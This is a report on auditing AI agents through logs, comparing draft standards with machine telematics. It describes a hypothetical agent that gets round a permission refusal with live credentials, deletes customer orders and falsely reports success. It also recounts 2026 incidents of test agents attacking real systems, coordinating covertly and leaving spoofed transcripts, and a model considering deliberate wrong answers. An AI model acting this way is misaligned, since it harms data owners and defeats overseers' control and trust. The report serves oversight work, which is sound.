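The database that received `DROP TABLE customers` can also log the command, independently of the harness. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) extends this approach so that each party keeps its own record. The user's software records what the user asked for and approved. The agent records its actions and anything it hands to other agents. Each outside service records the requests it received, rather than the agent's account of them.

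Their example is a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. Each of the three companies has a log that may be accurate, but none of the logs shows who changed the request from a cheap flight to business class.

To find out, an auditor has to link what the user intended, who passed the job to whom, what each agent had permission to do, and what each one did. The draft has a type of record for each: interaction, delegation, authorisation transition and action. All the records of one job share a trace identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. The companies would pass these identifiers along with their requests, for instance in the headers of web requests. The draft's sample records show what an auditor could do with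 them:

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | Agent 42 creates a calendar event for user 123, citing permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation | Agent 42 gives another agent permission to send email until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | Authorisation transition | User 123 approves writing to the calendar; until then agent 42 could only read it |

All three sample records have the same trace identifier. Together, they show an agent writing to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it, and passing on a permission to send email that no record shows it had. Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote the samples to illustrate the fields, so these conflicts are almost certainly accidental. Still, because each record looks fine alone, the conflicts appear only when somebody puts the records in order.

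The draft adds two optional services for stronger evidence. Attestation provides evidence about the software and settings that produced a record. A transparency log accepts records, never changes them, and returns a receipt, so nobody can later deny that a record existed. If the harness sent a record of the deletion to such a log at 07:30, the deployer could not remove it at 09:00 without being detected.

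According to the draft, the design fails if an outside service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes. It may also deter companies that would otherwise agree to it, because the trace identifiers and the list of earlier participants reveal who works with whom and how large a job is. A booking agency, for example, may not want an airline to learn which other agents handled a request. The draft suggests encrypting identifiers so that only an auditor can read them, or using a different identifier with each company, which makes the records harder to connect.

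The September 2026 version is a plan for further specifications, and its field names are placeholders, so developers cannot yet build compatible products from it. It lists the conversation format of Birkholz and colleagues as the main candidate for recording exchanges between a user and an agent. Work on the draft continued after the IETF declined to hold a session on a working group for agent auditing.

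### The ISO and European standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are jointly writing ISO/IEC 24970. Unlike the IETF drafts, it goes to a vote of national standards bodies. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. The standard is meant for use with a risk management system.

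The standard's scope covers all kinds of AI systems, from credit scoring to face recognition, so it is unlikely to define a tool call as closely as the IETF drafts do. An information model usually describes what kinds of information a log contains and how they relate, but doesn't set exact field names. The final draft may not even include an information model. The scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for that draft, mentions capabilities and requirements but no information model, while StandICT.eu's entry for the same stage still mentions one. If the committee has dropped the model, the standard could require AI systems to keep logs without making different developers' logs any more alike.

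According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), voting on the draft ran from November 18, 2025 to February 10, 2026, in parallel with the European process. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on June 5 that the draft had just become a Final Draft International Standard, normally the last stage before publication. Europe may take longer to publish its version. In January 2026, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed a date of June 14, 2027.

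Smith also reported on prEN 18229-1, the European counterpart, which a joint committee of the European standards bodies is writing. In June 2026 it was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote, so its text could still change considerably. Both standards relate to the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, and neither was final then.

Developers should check claims that a log format already conforms to these standards. Sharif's draft, for example, maps its fields to ISO/IEC 24970 but describes it as a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems. ISO/IEC 24970 is about logging and did not exist in 2023.

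## Matching telematics fields to agent actions

Some features of the telematics standard would work for agent logs almost unchanged, but others rely on traits specific to excavators and would fail with agents.

| Feature | Construction machine | AI agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The provider's server converts the manufacturer's format | The harness, a server or the monitoring software converts the developer's format | Good |
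| Common core | 19 data elements, most of them optional | Agent, time, tool and outcome | Good |
| Versions | The owner's program asks for a dated version | The same, if somebody fetches a stored log | Good |
| Delegated access | A token lets an outside firm fetch the data | A token lets an auditor fetch a session | Good |
| Totals | Hours and fuel | Running time, tokens and cost | Good |
| Identity | One serial number for one machine | One name for many copies and versions | Poor |
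| Meaning | A litre of fuel is the same on any site | The same command can be harmless or disastrous | Poor |
| Order | The last known value is usually enough | The sequence often matters most | Poor |
| Content | Numbers and short codes | Free text that may contain passwords | Poor |
| Faults | Each manufacturer defines its own codes | Each developer names its own errors | Close, and a weakness in both |

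### What carries over

Volvo could join the telematics standard by writing a translation program for its own server, and some AI developers already do something similar. According to Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, Claude Code can send its records over OpenTelemetry's protocol and fills in many of the common attributes itself, including the model and the tool name. Customers can rename any other attributes before the records reach Honeycomb. Arize, another monitoring firm, converts the common attributes into its own schema when they arrive. A deployer therefore needs little help from the developer, as long as the harness recorded the item.

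Greptime (2026) lists the changes to the common names in each release. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a dashboard that read only the old name would have shown no provider for an upgraded agent. ISO's dated versions would prevent this when a program fetches a stored log, but not when agent software sends its data without a request. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026) recommends that companies convert incoming data into their own format, so that a new name requires only one change to the conversion. It predicts more changes, because OpenTelemetry moved these conventions to a separate repository in June to work on them faster.

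Delegated access needs little adjustment. ISO (2016) lets a fleet owner give a software firm an access token. A deployer could do the same for an auditor, but would probably want to limit the token to one session, since agent logs can contain customers' data.

Running time, tokens and cost are the closest equivalents to hours and fuel. An excavator cannot run for more than 24 hours in a day, so a bigger daily jump on its hour meter is certainly an error, but forty copies of an agent can run for a combined 960 hours in a day. Tokens are a less reliable unit than litres because different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so cost is a better measure for a manager comparing developers.

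The common core would also need a way to mark a missing value. When Trackunit has a machine's altitude but not its position, it reports latitude and longitude as 0, which is a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. A person would probably notice that this location is wrong, but would find it much harder to notice the error if an agent log reported 0 deleted records because the harness had not counted them.

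### One session, recorded twice

Suppose a programmer asks an agent named data-cleaner to delete old test records. The agent makes five tool calls, and the fourth deletes live customer orders. If the developer followed the telematics model, its server might return this snapshot 15 minutes later:

```xml
<Agent snapshotTime="2026-11-30T07:45:00Z">
  <AgentID>data-cleaner</AgentID>
  <Running datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">false</Running>
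  <RunningHours datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">212.40</RunningHours>
  <TokensUsed datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">96412880</TokensUsed>
  <CostInDollars datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">318.55</CostInDollars>
  <ToolCalls datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">18204</ToolCalls>
  <FailedToolCalls datetime="2026-11-30T07:30:09Z">611</FailedToolCalls>
</Agent>
```

All of these figures are correct. Anyone who had saved the previous snapshot could subtract the old totals and find that the agent had made five calls, one of which failed. An event log of the same session would look like this:

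| Time | Entry | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:29:40 | Request | Delete the test records from before September | |
| 07:29:44 | Call 1, database | `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE created < '2026-09-01'` | 1,200 |
| 07:29:49 | Call 2, database | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created < '2026-09-01'` | Error: permission denied |
| 07:29:55 | Call 3, load settings | `db.env` | Address, user name and password of the live database |
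| 07:30:01 | Call 4, database | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created < '2026-09-01'` | 48,310 rows deleted |
| 07:30:05 | Call 5, database | `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE created < '2026-09-01'` | 0 |
| 07:30:09 | Reply | | The old test records are gone. |

The agent counted 1,200 old records in the test database, but the database rejected its command to delete them. The agent then loaded a settings file containing the login for the live database, repeated the command and deleted 48,310 orders. It checked that none were left and reported success, but the 1,200 test records are still there.

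Call 2 is the only failure in the snapshot, and it did no harm. Call 4 counts as a success, so an alarm for failed calls would flag call 2 instead of call 4.

| Question | Snapshot | Event log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run this morning? | Yes | Yes |
| What has it cost so far? | $318.55 | Only if the log has the cost of every session |
| What did it delete? | No answer | Orders from before September, but not their contents |
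| Did the programmer ask for that? | No answer | No, only for test records |
| How did it get into the live database? | No answer | With the login from call 3 |
| Why did it try? | No answer | Probably because of the refusal in call 2 |
| Did anyone approve it? | No answer | No answer, unless the log also records approvals |

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* says that OpenTelemetry has no attribute for such an approval, and argues that the conventions assume a reader who is looking for bugs. An auditor would want to know who authorised the agent and whether it stayed within its limits.

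Telematics time series would not fill the gap either, because each covers a single data element. Caterpillar, for example, has separate endpoints for location, switch status, operating hours and fault codes. With agent data in this form, an investigator would have to fetch the tool names, inputs and errors separately and match them by timestamp. That would work here, where the calls are seconds apart, but not when an agent makes several calls at once.

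*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual IETF draft, gives each record a sequence number and an optional link to its parent record. The numbers follow the order in which records reach the recorder, so they may not match the order in which simultaneous calls took effect. The links would be more useful here because they could connect the deletion to the step that led to it.

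### Which agent was it?

A serial number identifies one machine for its whole working life, and that machine can be in only one place at a time. The standard also allows for parts being changed. Trackunit's schema includes the engine's own number in the engine condition element, so an owner could tell if the engine had been replaced.

A company might run forty copies of data-cleaner, switch to a new model overnight and let each copy start sub-agents. Emirdag uses three fields to track this. The agent identifier stays the same through restarts and model updates. The version covers the model and the software framework around it. An optional workload identifier identifies one running copy. If the deployer leaves out the workload identifier, the log shows that data-cleaner deleted the orders, but not which copy did it.

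None of the three fields covers the agent's standing instructions. Changing these instructions can alter an agent's behavior much more than a new engine alters how an excavator digs. For example, a deployer could add "resolve permission errors yourself" and make the agent more dangerous without changing its identifiers or version.

In Emirdag's scheme, a sub-agent with its own identifier has its own chain of records, and there is no fixed order between the records in its chain and those in data-cleaner's. If data-cleaner had passed the deletion to a sub-agent, an investigator would depend on the optional link to connect the two chains.

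*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes an identifier closer to a permanent serial number. The governance platform that registers an agent signs a founding document for it, and the document's hash is the agent's identifier for life. Like a vehicle register, the platform's log records when it creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent. The log could show that data-cleaner was active at 07:30 and that the platform suspended it at 08:00, but it would not normally have an entry for any of the five tool calls.

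### The same command, two results

A reading of fifteen litres of diesel is the same whether the excavator dug the right trench or the wrong one. Similarly, calls 2 and 4 have exactly the same text, but call 2 did nothing and call 4 destroyed 48,310 orders. The text of call 4 doesn't name the live database, so the reader has to work out from call 3 that the call ran there.

This is a particular problem for formats that store hashes instead of text, as Emirdag's and Sharif's drafts do. If the database's address isn't part of the tool's input, calls 2 and 4 have the same input hash. A log format could fix this case by requiring the address and account for every command. But there is no natural limit to the context that could matter. The deletion would have been fine if the programmer's manager had decided that morning to clear out the old orders, and a harness can't record a decision made in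 a conversation in the corridor.

Call 3 is the most useful entry in the log and the most dangerous to keep, because its output contains a working password, which an hour reading can't. Anyone who can read the log may be able to log in to the live database, but if the deployer removes the whole output, an investigator can no longer tell which database the agent connected to.

Emirdag's draft includes a redaction receipt, which records which field the deployer removed, when, and under which policy, and keeps a hash of the original. A full-text log could do the same, but tool output is often one block of text, so the harness would first have to separate a password from an address. It should also avoid keeping a plain hash of a short password, which is easy to guess. OpenTelemetry, as TinyFish notes, lets software store the text elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. A company could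 then show the timings to many people while restricting the text to very few.

### Error names and action categories

OpenTelemetry leaves most error names to each developer, just as the telematics standard leaves fault codes to each manufacturer. Its only shared error type is `_OTHER`, a fallback. Otherwise the software should report a name such as the provider's own error code and document the names it uses. The refusal in call 2 could appear as `403` in one developer's log, `PermissionError` in another's and `insufficient_privilege` in a third. All three would be valid, so a program that counts refusals across developers would need a translation table.

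Descriptions help people more than they help programs. Trackunit's *AEMP ISO Faults* (2026) announced that customers can now get fault descriptions in their preferred language if a translation exists.

Cars have a better system for fault codes. ISO (2010) separates core trouble codes, which ISO and SAE control, from those that each manufacturer controls. The code P0301, for example, means a misfire in the first cylinder on any make. Cars must report the standard codes when they detect a malfunction (ISO, 2015), and SAE maintains a register of the codes and their descriptions. The construction associations' list of 42 fault codes came with no comparable requirement.

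AI developers could start with a short list of shared error names, such as permission denied, not found, timed out, and stopped by a person, and keep their own names alongside. That would make call 2 comparable across developers. Call 4 was not an error, so comparing it would require the log to have shared categories of action.

Emirdag lists eight action types, most of them financial and none for deletion. One company might put call 4 under `regulated_data_access`, which includes modifying protected data. Another might choose `configuration_change`, the type for changes to an outside system that are hard to undo. A third could create its own type, as the draft allows. The first choice would put the loss of 48,310 orders in the same category as viewing one customer's address. The draft also has a flag for tool calls that write data. This flag would distinguish call 4 from calls 1 and 5, but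 not from a call that saves a note.

It would be better to classify actions by their effect: read, create, change, delete, send, pay, run a program, or hand a task to another agent. The log would also need to record the target, the number of items affected and whether anyone can undo the action. A deployer could then set one alarm for any agent that irreversibly deletes more than 1,000 items. Somebody would have to maintain the list of categories, as SAE does for cars, and developers should keep the original command next to the category in case the category is wrong.

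It often will be, because the harness has only the text of the command. `DELETE FROM orders` is easy to classify, but `./cleanup.sh` could do anything. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging tool that also records an agent's traffic with databases, files and web services, including the number of rows involved in a database query. That would reveal the 48,310 rows. However, the tool works by modifying the code libraries used by the agent's own program, so a separate script that contacts the database directly could go unrecorded. The database's own log would be more reliable.

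### How much there is to store

A server that returns all 19 telematics elements every 15 minutes sends 19 × 96 = 1,824 values a day for one machine. An operating-hours reading takes about 105 characters in XML. If the other readings are similar in length, a day's data comes to about 190 kilobytes. Much of that is repetition, since few readings change while an excavator is parked overnight.

AgentTrace typically records two events for each successful call, one at the start and one at the end. In the deletion session, data-cleaner makes a call about every six seconds. At that pace it would make 14,400 calls and produce 28,800 events in a day. That is nearly 16 times the number of values from the excavator, and each event has several fields. At one kilobyte per event, a year of events would take about 10.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

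Free text adds far more data. A single tool result of 10,000 lines of 80 characters each takes up 800 kilobytes, more than four days of excavator data. Large logs are also hard to search. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry at first recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many small events that were difficult to query. Software can now record the chat history in the span or in one larger event.

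Owners can safely discard most telematics readings, but a random sample of agent events would probably miss the deletion. A company could save space by keeping every action that changes something and discarding most reads, but it might then lose call 3, a read that is needed to explain call 4.

### Who controls the recorder

A manufacturer usually runs the server that holds its machines' data, so an owner cannot easily lower a machine's recorded hours to raise its sale price. A buyer can also inspect the machine for wear. But after data-cleaner's session ends, the only evidence of what the agent did is the missing orders and whatever somebody recorded.

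Four parties could run the recorder, and three of them might be at fault:

| Who records | What they can see | What the log might show against them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All five calls, if they pass through its servers | The model got around a refusal |
| Deployer | Everything the harness records | It left the live password where the agent could read it |
| Operator of the database | The login, the command and the 48,310 rows, but not the request | It allowed a mass deletion without confirmation |
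| Independent third party | Only what the others send | Nothing |

In Emirdag's draft, the deployer's software captures and signs each record, and an independent custodian stores it permanently. If one company has both roles, Emirdag writes, "the tamper-evidence guarantees are void". Emirdag also argues that a gap in the sequence numbers would expose a suppressed record, even if somebody had taken over the capture software. But this works only if the record already had a number. If the software never records an action, such as a deletion, the next action gets the next number and there is no gap.

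In Hood's draft, the governance platform signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge its own history. As with Sharif's separate recorder, this helps less if the deployer owns the platform. Hood leaves the detailed rules for outside witnesses to a later version, and a witness would confirm only that the log was consistent, not that it was complete.

The deployer's incentive to leave something out can be large. Suppose the deletion cost customers $1 million, and they are certain to recover it with the log but have only a 30 percent chance without it. Omitting call 4 then saves the deployer an expected $700,000 if nobody finds out. If the omission is discovered, the deployer pays the full million plus a penalty. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed $700,000 to make the omission unprofitable on average. With a 90 percent chance, it has to exceed about $78,000.

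A second recorder is probably the simplest way to raise the chance of discovery. The database's log would show 48,310 deletions at 07:30:01 that are missing from the harness's log. But a deployer that also runs the database can edit both logs, so the second log is much stronger evidence if another company operates the database, or at least receives a copy of its log as it is written.

AgentTrace lets an agent carry on when it cannot write to the log. This is sensible for debugging, where a full disk shouldn't stop the work, but it also lets a deployer blame any missing entry on a technical fault. For deletions and payments, the harness should not act until the recorder confirms that it has saved the command.

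## What tests and incident investigations show about agent logs

A schema alone cannot show whether real agents produce the data it needs, or whether that data would explain a failure. Evidence on both questions comes from 2026, when researchers converted and analysed large collections of agent logs, and several organisations had to work out from their own logs how agents had targeted other people's systems.

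### Converting 1,452 sessions

The IETF draft on conversation records was developed from work with real session files. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an early working copy of the draft, describes 1,452 sessions from five coding agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor. The sessions covered 13 combinations of agent and model. In every session the agent tried to fix a known security flaw in a program.

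A converter read each agent's own files and moved whatever it recognised into common fields. It kept the rest under the agent's original field names, so that the conversion would lose nothing. Birkholz and Heldt noted how many of the five agents supplied each item:

| Item | Agents that record it |
|---|---|
| Type of entry | 5 |
| Name and input of each tool call | 5 |
| Output of each tool call | 4 |
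| Time of each entry | 4 |
| Session identifier | 4 |
| Model | 4 |
| Tokens read and written | 4 |
| Link between a tool call and its result | 3 |
| Whether the call succeeded | 3 |
| Cost in dollars | 1 |

They describe the type, time, identifier and content of an entry as universal fields, but by their own count only the type appears in all five formats. Cursor's files had no times, identifiers or model name. Where the schema required a value that Cursor lacked, the converter supplied one. It entered the model as "unknown", which was accurate, but it also generated a session identifier that a reader of the finished record could not distinguish from one Cursor had assigned.

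One of the five agents did not record the output of its tools. Its log of a deletion would contain `DROP TABLE customers` but not the database's reply.

The converted records also contain an example of one field name with two meanings. In a sample reply from Claude Code, the common field for input tokens is 3 and the field for cached tokens is 15,360. The input count evidently excludes cached tokens, whereas OpenTelemetry's convention includes them and would give at least 15,363. A dashboard that combined the two kinds of record would make Claude Code look much cheaper to run than it is.

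In the same sample, Claude Code's link to the preceding message keeps its original name, `parentUuid`, even though the schema has a common field for it. The sample may not match the converter's output. But a program that read only the common fields would find no link, and would have to parse Claude Code's own format to recover it. The most detailed record of file changes is also outside the common fields. OpenCode saves the text of a file before and after each edit, with the number of lines added and deleted. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, someone would have to compare each edit with the original file to find out which lines changed.

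Birkholz and Heldt report that all 13 combinations fit the schema. The test was easy to pass because most fields were optional and the schema accepted any extra ones. The sessions also covered only one kind of task and used February versions of five of the at least nine known coding agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that browse the web, make payments or hand work to each other.

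Even so, all five agents in the exercise already save the name and input of every tool call, so a common core could include the text of commands from the start. If developers agreed to share only times and tool names, they would be doing so for commercial rather than technical reasons.

### What full logs revealed that scores hid

Researchers test agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark called τ-Bench Airline. The agent plays an airline's customer service representative, talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and follows a written policy. The paper's score is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five attempts.

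Thirteen models averaged 20.8 percent on the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues then gave two other models the full instructions, the log, the agent's final answer and the expected answer for each task, and asked whether the grader should have accepted the result. The researchers checked the verdicts by hand and found faults in 25 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. On the 25 tasks without faults, the thirteen models averaged 40 percent.

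The average agent completed 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (20.8 percent) and 10 of the 25 left after the faulty ones were removed (40 percent), so the faulty half had added less than half a task to the average result. Kirgis and colleagues had started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whatever caused the failures. The doubled score is therefore a better measure only if they were right that the tasks were faulty. Another team had independently found many of the same problems, which supports their judgement.

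They also counted how often the simulated customer persuaded an agent to grant refunds, credits or upgrades that the policy forbade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo granted them about four times as often, a difference an airline would have missed if it had compared only the scores.

Different findings need different parts of the log. The examples below come from Kirgis and colleagues and from Dubois and colleagues:

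| Finding | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| The expected answer contradicted the agent's instructions | The instructions and the grading |
| An agent copied a bug fix from the project's history | Tool calls, and the instructions, to show that copying was not the task |
| An agent charged a customer more than double the right amount | The inputs of tool calls |
| An error message contained the folder name `/benchmark/` and so gave away that the task was a test | The outputs of tool calls |
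| A model considered giving wrong answers on purpose | The reasoning |

A log of only times and tool names would support none of these findings. Tool calls with their inputs and outputs would support some, but the instructions matter surprisingly often. The instructions are also hard to collect, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's developer may each supply a part.

Dubois and colleagues show why somebody has to read the text of agent logs. Their agents did worse than expected on a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, which the team ran ten times. In some low-scoring logs, the agent had declined to take a key step because it was "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway, so the score partly measured willingness instead of skill. The team searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because the models phrased them in so many ways.

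Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before their search. That is sensible for comparing scores, but it could be a serious mistake in an incident inquiry. The worst run that Anthropic found in its own tests in 2026 ended when the session timed out, so a filter for completed runs might have removed it.

Some of Kirgis's co-authors work for Transluce, Meridian Labs and Apollo Research, which make tools for analysing logs, so they have a stake in log analysis. They want common formats so that researchers can check each other's results. But they also value the present variety of formats because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor one.

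### What current logging methods leave out

The survey by Wang and colleagues compares 16 published methods of logging agents on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a method records inputs and results. Most record individual calls to models and tools, but far fewer record an agent's reasoning, the permissions it had, or how work passed from one agent to another.

The survey also groups methods by where the recorder runs. Most build it into the agent's own software, where it can record which step of the task led to each call. A smaller group records from outside, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AgentSight does this by monitoring the agent's encrypted traffic and its effects on the operating system, without changing the agent's program. An outside recorder can capture actions that the agent's own software misses, but someone then has to work out which agent took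 each action and why. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the two.

Software can sometimes reconstruct what a log lacks. A system called Watson uses an agent's inputs and outputs to infer what its reasoning might have been. This may help a programmer find a bug, but an investigator should keep the inferred text separate from the log, because the agent never produced it.

Most converters need a separate adapter for each format. One system, FOAP, uses a language model to convert events as they arrive, so it handles changing formats better. In tests of the prototype, however, conversions failed more often as the events became more varied. FOAP also keeps the original events, so readers can consult them when a conversion fails.

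### Searching for incidents after the fact

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within a day. In each, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional target in a sealed environment, but the environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet, and Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems.

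Anthropic held the records that revealed the incidents, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them. Their own systems may well have recorded the access, but an independent record only helps if somebody reads it. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A company that kept a random one percent of its logs would have had about a 6 percent chance of keeping at least one of the six.

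The first search also missed a set of files, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. A company has to know where all its logs are before it can search them, and a common format would not have helped with that.

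Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but those four are the only cases anyone can use to check the search, so it is hard to say what else it might have missed.

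The method depended on having the full text of inputs and outputs. If the records had held hashes instead, as in Sharif's draft, the first scan would have had no web addresses to find. The method also depended on old files, because the first three incidents dated back as far as April and the fourth was at least six months old when Anthropic found it. Claude Code's default 30-day retention period would have deleted every transcript from April and January. Even a six-month minimum would have allowed a company to delete the January transcript just before the search reached it. The one-year minimum that Birkholz and colleagues recommend would have covered all four incidents.

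### What the transcripts could not settle

In July, Anthropic concluded from the models' written reasoning that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic then tested this explanation and withdrew it in September, although the transcripts had not changed. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

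The most serious case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Throughout the 1,881-action transcript, the model repeatedly calls its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool call's output in isolation to other copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1 percent.

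Anthropic next restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The model still acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

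Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about possible harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of cases, and in 27 percent when the question was described to it as a private note. Because the answers changed with the wording, even a complete log of the model's explanations would have been poor evidence of its motives.

None of this settled whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and tools that examine the model's internal activity gave only weak hints that its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic also could not find a single cause in the model's training. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning,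 which makes that reasoning a less complete record.

A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reviews transcripts, including the model's reasoning, after a run. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that read the commands and their results before the reasoning might be less likely to make this mistake.

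A transcript alone would have supported the July explanation. To test it, Anthropic needed the exact models, including an internal version it never planned to release, and everything they had seen at each step. The harness compacted the session twice, replacing earlier material with a shorter version so that the model could continue. The model's answers about real-world harm shifted after the second compaction. A log that kept the whole conversation but not the shortened version would misrepresent what the model saw afterward.

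Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but held back the rest to protect the affected organisations. Outsiders can read the transcript, but few can restart the model from the middle of it, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

### An alarm from network traffic

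The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own on July 28, 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. The team contained the incident within about an hour and then examined the agents' records. Ten of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 such actions. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to July 25 to 28 and says that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no harm.

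The alarm took three days, compared with about three months for the oldest of the incidents Anthropic reported in July. It was triggered by the amount of data leaving a network, which is the kind of figure a telematics snapshot carries. A common format for agents could include the amount of data sent to outside addresses among its basic elements, along with running time and cost. A deployer could watch that figure for every agent, whichever company made it, and open the full log when it looked wrong.

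But a total would not have been enough to identify the 19 actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, while in Anthropic's tests the model had it by mistake. Anthropic could therefore search for any sign of internet access. At AISI, that search would have flagged runs with no misbehaviour, so somebody had to judge what each agent had done. AISI later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour.

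### Outside investigators

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face incident at its offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI held the records and could redact the report. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers cannot check this because they cannot see what was removed.

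About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's figures in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An investigator who read the sessions one at a time would see each agent's part but could easily miss the coordination. Wang and colleagues found that links between agents are among the items that logging methods record least consistently.

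According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed. Comparing a transcript with a record kept elsewhere, such as the network's own log, would be a better check than verifying its signature, because a spoofed transcript could still have a valid signature.

METR has since signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators who move from one developer to another would gain the most from a common format, because the same search tools would work at both. An investigator with six days on site who spends one of them learning a file layout loses a sixth of the available time.

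All of these investigations required an invitation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the voluntary inquiries produced useful lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a standing arrangement for learning from such incidents. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists drafters including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. The drafters belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

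Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* sets out the draft's terms. Members would report an incident if an AI system:

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to report an incident even if the target was mistakenly believed to be simulated, so the draft would cover Anthropic's incidents under either of the company's explanations. But if data-cleaner, the agent in the earlier example, deleted 48,310 orders from its own deployer's database, the deployer might not have to report it.

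Members would have to preserve prompts, traces of what the agent did, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* counts nine categories in all, including human approvals. TinyFish warns that institutions relying on the list could miss an event that lacks the listed evidence. The categories don't specify how members lay out their files, so SAFE's analysts would need converters like the one Birkholz and Heldt used.

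The draft has several deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on remedies | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for notifying customers.

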